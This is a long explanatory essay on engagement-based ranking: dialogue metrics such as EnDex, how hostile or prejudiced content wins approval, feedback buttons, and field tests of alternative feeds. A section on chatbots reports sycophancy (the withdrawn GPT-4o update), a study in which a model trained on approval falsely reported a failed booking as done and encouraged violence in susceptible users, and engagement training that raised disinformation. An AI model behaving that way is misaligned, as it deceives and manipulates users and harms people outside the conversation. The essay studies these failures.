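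EnDex learned to measure engagingness to some extent from reactions alone. It led most clearly on Reddit comments, the kind of text it was trained on. But USL-H did better on both test sets that included chatbot replies, which is a serious weakness in a metric for chatbots. On FED, checking for a question worked better than either version of EnDex.

None of these tests shows whether the corrections worked, because the raters judged engagingness or coherence, not hostility. The instructions for the Reddit test set might have favoured hostile replies. Raters were to count a reply as engaging if it met any one of several conditions, including "emotional/informative interaction" and funny or creative language, so a witty insult would qualify. The raters agreed only fairly well (a kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The set was also small, with 150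 examples according to the main text and 300 according to the appendix.

Xu and colleagues tested the four parts of the score separately. For each test, they kept the same non-engaging examples and chose the engaging ones using only one part. Replies, attention and emotion each produced a fairly good model. Votes did less well, which may be why they have the lowest weight. The test didn't compare EnDex with and without the flag or the tone rule, so we can't tell how much either one changed the finished metric.

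### Metrics before and after EnDex

Researchers had already used Reddit reactions to rank chatbot replies. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* introduced DialogRPT, a set of models trained on 133 million pairs of responses. Comparing responses in pairs was meant to limit the influence of factors other than engagingness. It handles busy threads more neatly than EnDex's adjustment, because two replies to the same message start with much the same audience.

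In March 2023, a few months after EnDex appeared, Jiang, Vakulenko and de Rijke (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Turn-level Engagingness Evaluator for Dialogues*, replaced reactions with the length of the conversation. Their model, WeSEE, learns to predict how much of a conversation is still to come after each message:

remaining depth = (total messages − position of this message) / (total messages − 1)

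In a conversation of eight messages, the second message scores 6/7, or 0.86, and the last scores 0. WeSEE's rank correlation with human ratings on FED was 0.38, compared with 0.23 for EnDex. WeSEE also sets predictions below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, a kind of safeguard missing from EnDex's printed formulas.

Conversation length has the same fault as a reply count, because an argument can keep a conversation going. WeSEE has no correction for this, though it was trained on conversations created for research, where people probably had less reason to fight than on Reddit. Scoring by length can also penalise a useful answer. In one of the paper's examples, WeSEE gives 0.18 to a doctor's reply that recommends rest and water and offers a prescription. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that high engagingness may be a sign of poor performance in a system meant to complete a task.

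Later in 2023, researchers began prompting large language models to judge dialogue directly. *MEEP* (Ferron, Shore and colleagues, 2023) did this for engagingness in several languages. *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) combined prompted models with existing metrics and took first place in both parts of a public competition on scoring dialogue. A developer can instruct such a model to mark down hostility, but the result then depends on what the model classifies as hostile.

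The most recent successor, PMIScore, measures how closely a reply depends on the conversation before it. Guo, Huang and Kong (2026), in *PMIScore*, define engagement as:

PMI = log [P(reply | conversation) / P(reply)]

A stock phrase such as "That's interesting" is about equally likely in any conversation, so it scores near 0. A reply that is 100 times more likely after a particular conversation than in general scores about 4.6. To estimate the ratio, the researchers train a small neural network to distinguish real conversation-reply pairs from randomly mismatched ones.

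PMIScore doesn't use votes, so it avoids the problems they cause for EnDex. But an insult aimed at something a person has just said depends closely on the conversation, so it could score as high as a thoughtful answer. PMIScore matched human ratings better than MEEP did, but the raters judged relevance, and an insult can be relevant.

Developers still use engagingness scores to improve chatbots. In *Multi-Dimensional Prompt Chaining to Improve Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (2026), a small language model rewrites its own reply to make it more engaging. The model learns from a few examples, which the researchers checked with UniEval, a metric that scores engagingness alongside qualities such as coherence and naturalness. UniEval doesn't score hostility, though *The Oracle Has Spoken* (2025) found it broadly reliable for the qualities it covers.

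Some evaluations now report many qualities separately, so a high mark for engagement can't hide a low mark for something else, as it can in a sum like EnDex's. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025) describes entries to a competition that scored whole conversations on ten dimensions. Separate scores are not necessarily more accurate, though. The trained models in that paper did well on the validation data but worse on conversations they had not seen.

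### Auditing a composite score

Xu and colleagues recognised that their corrections were incomplete. They left it to future work to account for "the darker aspects of engagingness" and to make EnDex distinguish positive from negative engagement. They also scored only single replies because collecting whole Reddit threads took too much computing power. As a result, EnDex can't track a conversation as it turns into a quarrel.

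The problems in EnDex suggest some checks for any score that adds up several signals:

1. Work out each part's share of the maximum score, and mark the parts that a correction can change. In EnDex, two-thirds of the weight has no correction.
2. Score a quarrel and a friendly exchange by hand, then calculate the highest score a completely hostile thread could get.
3. Try zero, negative and very large values in every formula, including any adjustment that comes before the main one.
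4. Compare each correction's description with its formula. A rule that only withholds a bonus doesn't punish anything.
5. Confirm that the data contain what the formula needs, such as separate downvotes, and find out whether the platform altered the numbers.
6. Check whether a filter has removed the harmful examples that the model needs to learn from.
7. Switch off one correction at a time, retrain the model if there is one, and ask readers to rate the hostility of the items whose scores change most.

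## Harmful content that passes all three checks

Even with its arithmetic fixed, a metric like EnDex would miss some harmful content, because subtracting downvotes, penalising controversy and scoring tone all depend on somebody objecting where software can record it. Software records no objection when a like-minded group applauds a prejudice, when people watch something they dislike without reacting, when a platform hides a post from everyone who would complain, or when a chatbot flatters the only person who will rate its reply.

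### Prejudice that a group applauds

The polite post suggesting that families from a certain country would be happier elsewhere can pass all three checks if nearly everyone in the residents' group agrees with it. Admiring replies already help it under a tone rule. If it also gets 95 upvotes and 5 downvotes, its net score of 90 and lower confidence bound of 0.91 are both excellent, and its upvote share of 0.95 is far outside the range that triggers Reddit's controversy flag.

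*Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (Efstratiou, 2024) gives some idea of who gets rewarded in one-sided communities. It covers four political communities on Reddit, from the far left to the far right, between 2016 and 2019. Some of their members also took part in r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion and moderators insist on civility. Efstratiou matched these members with others who had commented about as much, in about as many places, but had never taken part in r/changemyview.

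The members who sought out opposing views wrote less hostile comments but got lower net scores in their home communities. The gap was widest in r/SandersForPresident, where they averaged 8.4 points per comment and the others averaged 10.2. It was narrowest in r/Conservative, where the averages were 9.4 and 9.6, a difference that could be chance. Typical comments from the two groups scored much the same. Efstratiou infers that the difference lies mainly in the most popular comments, which are also the ones most people see.

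This is only indirect evidence that the communities rewarded hostility. The open-minded members also wrote longer comments that were harder to read, which may have lowered their scores. An earlier study that Efstratiou cites examined the comments themselves. It found that on r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, the 1,000 most upvoted comments of 2017 contained substantially more hateful and extreme speech than comments with fewer upvotes. This happened even though Reddit already subtracted downvotes. In 2020 Reddit banned the forum, along with the far-left r/ChapoTrapHouse, for violations that included promoting violence.

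Upvotes may also affect what people write next. According to the social approval theory of online hate, people post hate mainly to win praise from like-minded readers. Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, examined 110 million messages from Parler, a barely moderated network that was popular with American conservatives. When a hateful post got more upvotes, its author's next post was less likely to contain hate, but their posts over the following week were more likely to. One suggested reason is that people often post again before they have seen most of their votes, which could explain the delayed increase but not the initial decrease.

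Parler let readers downvote comments but not posts. When a hateful comment drew both upvotes and downvotes, the upvotes were less strongly linked to later hate over periods from a week to three months. A few dissenters in the audience may therefore help, but a group united in a prejudice has hardly any dissenters.

Results from other networks conflict. Markowitz and Taylor describe a study of Gab, a network similar to Parler, that found no link between likes on a hateful post and the toxicity of what its author wrote afterwards. Another, on anti-Muslim and anti-Jewish posts on X, found that likes preceded more hate. These studies are all correlational. Someone who is becoming more committed to a hateful cause might gain admirers and write nastier posts at the same time, without the admirers causing the change.

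### Watching without voting

When a viewer watches a cruel video to the end and scrolls on, the platform has no vote to count or reply to check for tone. It records only the viewing time, which normally counts in the video's favour.

Watch time seems to count for a lot. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching a video changed an account's recommendations more than any other action, with following an account second. The audit used TikTok's website, where deliberate actions such as likes may count for less than in the app. It also failed to reproduce several earlier findings, so its own may not hold for long. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) reports large and persistent shifts from what it calls small differences in watch time, between 3 and 60 seconds. That range is not small, though, because a minute is long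 enough to watch many of these videos in full.

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) found that people did not skip videos they reported any sooner than other videos, which makes viewing time a poor guide to what they object to. The paper used a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, covering 7,601 people who had used its "Do not recommend" or "Report" buttons at least once. The share of a video that people watched had the same distribution for reported and unreported videos. In both groups, people skipped many videos almost at once and watched many others in full. This result seems to conflict with the paper's proposal to use very short views as an early sign of unwanted content.

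Even these people rarely reported videos. About 60% reported fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they saw, and 96% fewer than one in 100. In the sample they came from, about 71% of users gave no negative feedback all month.

Mark Zuckerberg described the same gap between attention and approval at Facebook in a 2018 post that Cunningham and colleagues quote. He wrote that people engage more with content the closer it gets to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

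#### Whether the buttons change anything

Viewers can express dislike with a button if they know where to find it. Two large tests on YouTube led to very different conclusions about how well this works.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran 139 automated accounts in August 2022. Each watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic, then used one method 40 times to try to get rid of the topic. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports a trial with 22,722 volunteers, whose browsers showed a "Stop Recommending" button on each video. Pressing it triggered one of YouTube's controls, which Mozilla had assigned at random.

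| Control | Automated accounts: fall in the topic's share of the homepage | Volunteers: bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 88% | 11% |
| Remove from watch history | 77% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 49% | 43% |
| Dislike | 45% for a video already watched, 30% for a recommended one | 12% |

The results differ partly because Liu and colleagues counted every video on the topic, while Mozilla counted videos similar to one the volunteer had rejected. The automated accounts also used one control over and over and did little else, while the volunteers went on using YouTube and may well have watched more of what they had rejected. Mozilla's figures are probably closer to what an ordinary user can expect.

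Even for the automated accounts, no control significantly changed the recommendations that YouTube shows beside a video. Many people also never try the controls. In a survey that Liu and colleagues ran alongside the audit, 44% of American users did not know that "not interested" existed. Almost everyone knew about the dislike button, but only 38% of those who'd had unwanted recommendations had used it to remove them.

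TikTok's "not interested" button did better in a recent test. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, copied the viewing history of one automated account to several others, then varied how those accounts behaved. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that watched each one and then marked it "not interested". The last figure was about the same as for an account with no history, so the explicit objection outweighed the viewing time.

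The effect didn't always last. The researchers ran 15 trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting, in which some accounts went back to watching the topic after 200 videos. The topic returned in 5 trials for accounts that had used the button and in 11 for accounts that had only skipped videos. Someone trying to give up betting videos could undo much of their progress by watching them again for one evening. They would also have to find the button, which TikTok puts in the "Share" menu or behind a long press.

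Users also report mixed results. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants had used "not interested", more than had used any other explicit signal, but some said platforms responded slowly or not at all.

### When only the people who object stop seeing it

A "not interested" button can remove harmful content for the person who presses it without helping anyone else. One topic in the YouTube audit was alt-right channels, which promote white nationalism and are often openly antisemitic. Pressing the button cut these channels from 18% of the homepage to zero. For the people the videos attack, the only change was that the channels lost one viewer who didn't want to watch them.

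Predicting who will object has the same effect, as with the offended and the amused viewer, and it also distorts the figures a platform might use to look for harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a town would dislike the post insulting neighbours who can't fill in a form, and that a tenth of those people would press "not interested". If the platform first shows the post to 100 people at random, about 30 will dislike it and 3 will complain, a complaint rate of 3%.

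The model then learns who tends to object, and the platform shows the post to 600 people who mostly don't. Only 12 of them dislike it, and one complains. The complaint rate over all 700 viewers is now about 0.6%. The post is as cruel as before and has reached seven times as many people, but it looks much less objectionable. Downvotes become rarer for the same reason, and the replies get friendlier. If people in the town become less willing to help neighbours with their forms, the platform's data won't show it.

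A mathematical guarantee can have the same gap. De Toni and colleagues propose a filter that keeps the expected share of unwanted videos in a user's recommendations below a chosen limit. It counts a video as unwanted if that user flags it. If a user enjoys hateful videos and never flags them, the measured risk is zero no matter how many appear in the feed. They do note that flagging a video as unwanted is different from reporting it as harmful.

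It is unclear how much harm of this kind there is, because none of these audits looked beyond the feed of the account that objected. Facebook has a partial measure from asking users whether posts are good or bad for the world, rather than whether they like them. In an internal analysis from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, posts with very high reach got fewer "good for the world" answers than average and more "bad for the world" ones. So people can recognise some harm in posts that spread widely. But members of a prejudiced group may think that spreading their views is good for the world, and their answers would count in the post's favour.

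### Chatbots with an audience of one

In a private conversation with a chatbot, only the user can rate a reply, so the votes can't split. A reply that flatters the user will probably earn a thumbs-up and a warm response. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a term that also covers excessive agreement.

Developers have long trained chatbots on which replies people prefer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of that preference.

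#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains a model by scoring its replies with several reward signals and adjusting it to produce more of the replies that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

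The added training signal already included thumbs-down ratings, but they presumably didn't help because people seldom give a thumbs-down to a reply that tells them they are right.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' ratings. It later said this was "the wrong call". The update reached all users on 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

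In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer account gives no figures, so it is uncertain how much the ratings were to blame and how much the other changes were.

#### What flattery does to users and to other people

Sycophancy extends beyond one faulty update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 2025 preprint of the study includes a test on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average. The voters may have made mistakes, but they would have to be wrong about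 half the time for the models to be right whenever they disagreed.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or not. People who got the flattering one rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so part of the harm falls on someone who isn't in the conversation and can't downvote the reply. The experiment measured people's intentions straight after the chat, and they may have apologised later anyway.

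Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic staff, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for replies that could leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take personal decisions out of their hands. The most common severe problem, a distorted view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. When Claude made moral judgements, they were most often about someone in the user's life, whom it might call "toxic" or "narcissistic".

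The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But ratings were well below average when the transcript showed that a user had already acted on Claude's words or judgement against their own values, often because the user expressed regret. When users had come to believe something false, ratings stayed above average. So a thumbs-down can record harm, but only once the user has noticed it. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

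#### Training on approval

Training a model directly on approval can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to report a successful booking when the booking tool had failed, because users liked that answer and couldn't see the error. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage violence or drug use when users wanted that encouragement.

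The model learned to manipulate susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of all users, and it behaved properly with the other 98%. A good average rating would hide this problem. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy. The researchers designed some of the simulated users to be easy to win over, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation but gives little evidence of how often that happens in real products.

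Competition for an audience has had milder effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated readers chose between two versions of each text, and the models learned from the winning versions and the readers' comments. The abstract reports that a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Those figures are for Qwen alone. Its posts beat those of its untrained version about 57.5% of the time. The table shows how many texts had each problem before and after training.

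| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

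Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models were told to be truthful. Most of the increases were small, and disinformation in Llama's posts fell. The simulated readers saw the posts without the news articles behind them, so they could not penalise an inflated death toll. Real people's choices may also push models towards harmful content. When human participants compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training, they chose the trained version in 56% of 925 comparisons.

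### What a ranking should leave alone

Some of this content doesn't need correcting. People are entitled to tastes that others dislike and opinions that others think are wrong, and a platform that overrides their approval has to replace their judgement with someone else's.

In like-minded groups, this defence covers ordinary partisanship. r/SandersForPresident existed to support a candidate, and its members did nothing wrong by preferring comments that supported him. The defence also covers much of the populist rhetoric that El and Zou count as potentially harmful, since voters can judge it for themselves. It doesn't cover a post urging residents to drive a family out, because the harm would fall on the family, who probably have no vote in the group. The votes on the two kinds of post can look identical, so the platform has to use rules and moderators to tell them apart, as Reddit eventually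 did with r/The_Donald.

Viewing time is harder to judge from outside. People often choose to watch things that upset them, such as war reporting, and a platform that treated discomfort as disapproval would hide reports they want to see. That doesn't excuse showing people videos they have plainly objected to, yet about 8% of the Kuaishou users later saw a video they had already reported. The relapses on TikTok are less clear-cut, because someone who starts watching cooking videos again has probably changed their mind, but someone who returns to betting videos may have tried to resist them and failed.

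The defence is strongest for personalised disapproval, as long as only the viewers are affected. Liu and colleagues note that a video that offends one person can be legal and enjoyable for others. Hiding it only from the person it offends seems fairer than hiding it from everyone. If a post leads its audience to treat other people badly, the audience's satisfaction is no longer a reason to leave it alone.

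For chatbots, Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Someone who wants help with a difficult message, or encouragement on a bad day, may get what they would choose on reflection. But nobody would choose to be told that a failed booking had gone through, however pleasant the reply. And when a chatbot condemns a user's partner after hearing one side of a quarrel, the user's approval doesn't represent the partner's view.

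## Other signals to rank by, and how they did in field tests

Votes, hides and replies come only from people who choose to react. To learn more, a platform can survey viewers about individual posts, rate the posts' quality, or check whether people who usually disagree approve of the same posts. It can also limit how much of the feed a few accounts fill, or use software to detect hostility directly.

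### Surveys on single items

A platform asks a small random sample of viewers a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" It then trains a model on the answers to predict how each viewer would answer for each post, just as it predicts likes. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already running such surveys.

With a reply weight of 10, the two posts about water bills scored 0.50 for the refund advice and 0.86 for the insult. Suppose the model also predicts that 60% of viewers would call the refund advice worth their time, against 25% for the insult. Adding this prediction to the score with a weight of 2 raises the advice to 1.70 and the insult to 1.36. Any weight above about 1.03 would put the advice first.

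Real predictions are less accurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. Most predictions from a model that weak are close to the average. If it predicted 45% and 40% for the two posts, the weight would have to exceed 7.2 to reverse their order, and such a large weight would also magnify the model's mistakes.

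The wording of the question matters too. Asking whether a post is "worth your time" sets a low bar, and several workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 out of 5. Platforms also got different answers when they asked "Does this post make you angry?" than when they asked whether it would make other people angry.

Surveys have a clear advantage over clicks in that ratings seem to depend less on where a post appears. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of r/popular with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of people choosing to read it by about 40%, but didn't significantly change how they rated its quality, relevance or trustworthiness. A model trained on clicks therefore partly learns the effects of the previous ranking.

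For 15 days in 2020, Facebook's ranking of political content also used predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

### Quality scores

An item's quality score is the same for every viewer. It can come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their ratings, or a simple rule. For example, Facebook has used the amount of organic traffic a website receives, presumably because a site that few people visit except through Facebook is more likely to be clickbait.

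Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, estimated the losses from using such a score in Reddit's largest politics community, where users discuss news articles. Moehring measured quality by the credibility rating of an article's publisher. He used a public copy of Reddit's code to recalculate each post's ranking score, then looked at moments when one post's score passed another's. The two scores were almost equal at those moments, so a sudden change in comments must have come from the change in position. Moving from second place to first brought 43.6% more comments.

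Moehring used these estimates to model which articles each user would comment on under other rankings. A ranking that favored credible publishers as much as possible would reduce comments by 5.0%. A compromise ranking would reduce comments by only 2.0% and raise credible publishers' share of the average user's comments by 6.8 percentage points, over half of the possible gain.

No real users saw these rankings, and the model cannot predict whether people would come back more or less often. A publisher's credibility is also a poor predictor of civility, since an accurate article can start a hostile thread.

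Facebook and YouTube have run longer tests on real users. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of people, and the terms against clickbait and "adsfarm" sites made the biggest difference. After a month, the group was viewing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active than them.

YouTube did the reverse, lowering the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues take both later results from books and don't say how large either gain was.

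### Cross-group approval

Community Notes, a feature of X formerly called Birdwatch, lets users add context to misleading posts. It favours notes that people who usually disagree both rate as helpful. The basic model behind it can be written as:

rating(u, n) = m + a_u + b_n + x_u × y_n

Here m is the average rating, a_u is how generous rater u tends to be, x_u is the rater's position on the axis that most divides raters, and y_n is how strongly note n appeals to one end of that axis. The remaining term, b_n, is the approval that taking sides can't explain, and the notes with the highest b_n rank highest. The software estimates these numbers from the ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics.

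In the earlier example of a forum split 80 to 20, a jibe that pleased only the majority got a higher share of upvotes than a careful argument that won over the whole minority and 30% of the majority.

Suppose the majority is at x = 1 and the minority at x = −1, with m and a_u left out for simplicity. For the jibe, b + y = 1 and b − y = 0, so b is 0.5. For the argument, b + y = 0.3 and b − y = 1, so b is 0.65 and the argument ranks first. The size of each group no longer matters. A stricter rule would rank by the lower of the two groups' approval rates, which is 0.30 for the argument and 0 for the jibe.

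Approval of this kind seems to identify better content. In 2020 Facebook found that comments were of much higher quality, with less bullying and more helpful language, when a politically diverse audience engaged with them. Twitter's researchers reported in 2022 that notes chosen this way scored higher for helpfulness and for correcting false information.

The method needs ratings from both sides, which a new post doesn't have and a like-minded group can't supply. It also corrects only for the main division among raters, so if left and right both dislike a small minority, a post attacking that minority gets a high score. A true statement that one side hates may do badly, because either side can withhold approval.

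### Limits on the loudest accounts

Suppose 40 members of the residents' group each post once a day and another posts 20 times. That person writes a third of the chronological feed. If the feed accepts at most two posts a day from anyone, their share falls to 2 of 42 posts, or about 5%.

A 2026 study in *Nature* tested a feed that included a softer version of this limit. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the researchers recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, the researchers randomly assigned each person a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed, or a "diversified extremity" feed, which ranked posts by the most prolific accounts lower.

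The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the nearly 80% figure probably describes outrage. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

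The feed tested in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the *Nature* paper, limited prolific accounts. According to the paper's peer review file, it also lowered toxic posts and raised constructive ones, although Kellogg Insight says the feed made no decisions about content. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

The diversified feed nevertheless showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed. The researchers found that prolific accounts wrote more than their share of toxic posts, but their content was also more constructive on average, so limiting these accounts can reduce both kinds of post. About a tenth of constructive posts also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed promoted.

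### A classifier for partisan hostility

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had a language model check political posts on X for eight attitudes. These include animosity towards the other party, support for political violence or undemocratic practices, and opposition to working across party lines. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four.

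Under this rule, a post that only calls the other party liars would probably stay where it was. A post that calls that party's voters traitors, calls for them to be jailed and condemns any senator who negotiates with the party could well reach four. The insult about water bills would probably also stay where it was, because it has nothing to do with parties.

The researchers tested the classifier in the summer of 2024 with a browser extension that reordered people's feeds as they loaded. After three days of ordinary feeds, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts down in one experiment and inserting extra ones in another. Each experiment had its own control group. In all, 727 people completed the first experiment and 529 completed the second.

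Hostile posts had made up 10.6% of what participants saw, and moving them down cut exposure by 91%. Participants whose feeds were changed this way rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. But moving hostile posts up cooled feelings by 2.5 degrees, which makes a fluke less likely. In surveys inside the feed, moving the posts down also reduced anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by nearly 4, but neither effect was detectable in the survey after the experiment.

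The classifier added about three seconds to the feed's first load, though a platform could score posts in advance. Deciding what counts as hostile is a harder problem, because someone has to choose the attitudes and the cutoff. These eight attitudes come from research on American party politics.

### Hiding toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues went further and used a browser extension to hide toxic posts altogether for randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The sample was 742 people, according to *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), a ProMarket article by one of the researchers. In a 2023 draft, the researchers reported that their software classed 6.6% of the content displayed to users as toxic.

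Hiding toxic content reduced the time people spent on their feeds and the number of adverts they saw, and made what they wrote less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts arouse curiosity, which would help explain why people spend longer on feeds that contain them.

A fall in total toxic sharing is weaker evidence of better behaviour. In the large experiment reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), toxic shares fell mainly because people viewed fewer posts, and partly because they became less likely to share the toxic ones.

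Filters had no such effects on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours who join under their real names. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes two trials with 100,000 users each. The first, in 2022, hid offensive comments only after someone had reported them. Many people had already read them by then, so views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. The second, which began in November 2023, scored posts as soon as people wrote them and cut views of offensive posts by 95%.

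Neither trial changed how often people visited or how much they viewed or posted, and people wrote as many offensive posts as before. One likely reason is that there was little to remove. In the month before the first trial, users saw an average of two offensive comments out of more than 300.

#### A possible cost to mental health

The most surprising result comes from *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), which followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks with toxic posts hidden, an index of anxiety and depression symptoms had risen by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control groups. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, and loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Hiding a similar number of non-toxic posts at random had no effect on mental health, so seeing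 fewer posts doesn't by itself explain the result.

The harm was greater for people whose feeds came more from peers than from big accounts. The researchers suggest that you also learn what your friends are worried about from their angry posts, and that hiding those posts leaves you more cut off.

The filter's low threshold may also have contributed. It hid posts with a toxicity score above 0.33. The score is the predicted fraction of people who would call a post toxic, so the filter hid many posts that most readers would have found acceptable. Nextdoor's second trial used a threshold of 0.70.

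This is one fairly small study that needs repeating, but it gives any team that hides toxic posts a good reason to measure loneliness. The researchers suggest labelling such posts and letting people decide whether to open them, or filtering friends' posts more lightly than those of influencers and institutions.

### Five rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compared several of these ideas in one experiment. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American desktop users. The sample was 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings as a control group. The others got one of five alternatives:

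| Ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the two parties |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
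| Add News | Added news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible sources |

Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. Two rankings had significant effects by themselves. Add News reduced the index by 0.044 standard deviations, and the ranking that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones reduced it by 0.042.

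Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to cross-group approval, had an effect in the same direction, but it was not significant. The ranking used a language model's predictions of what each party would like, so it didn't test real approval from both sides.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. The experiment found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and even Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news.

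The evidence for the polarization result is only moderately strong. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and if these were independent, chance alone would make at least one significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time. But all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size.

### Does less hostility cost engagement?

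The test results seem to conflict on whether a calmer feed lowers engagement, partly because the tests removed different things and ran for different lengths of time.

| Test | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
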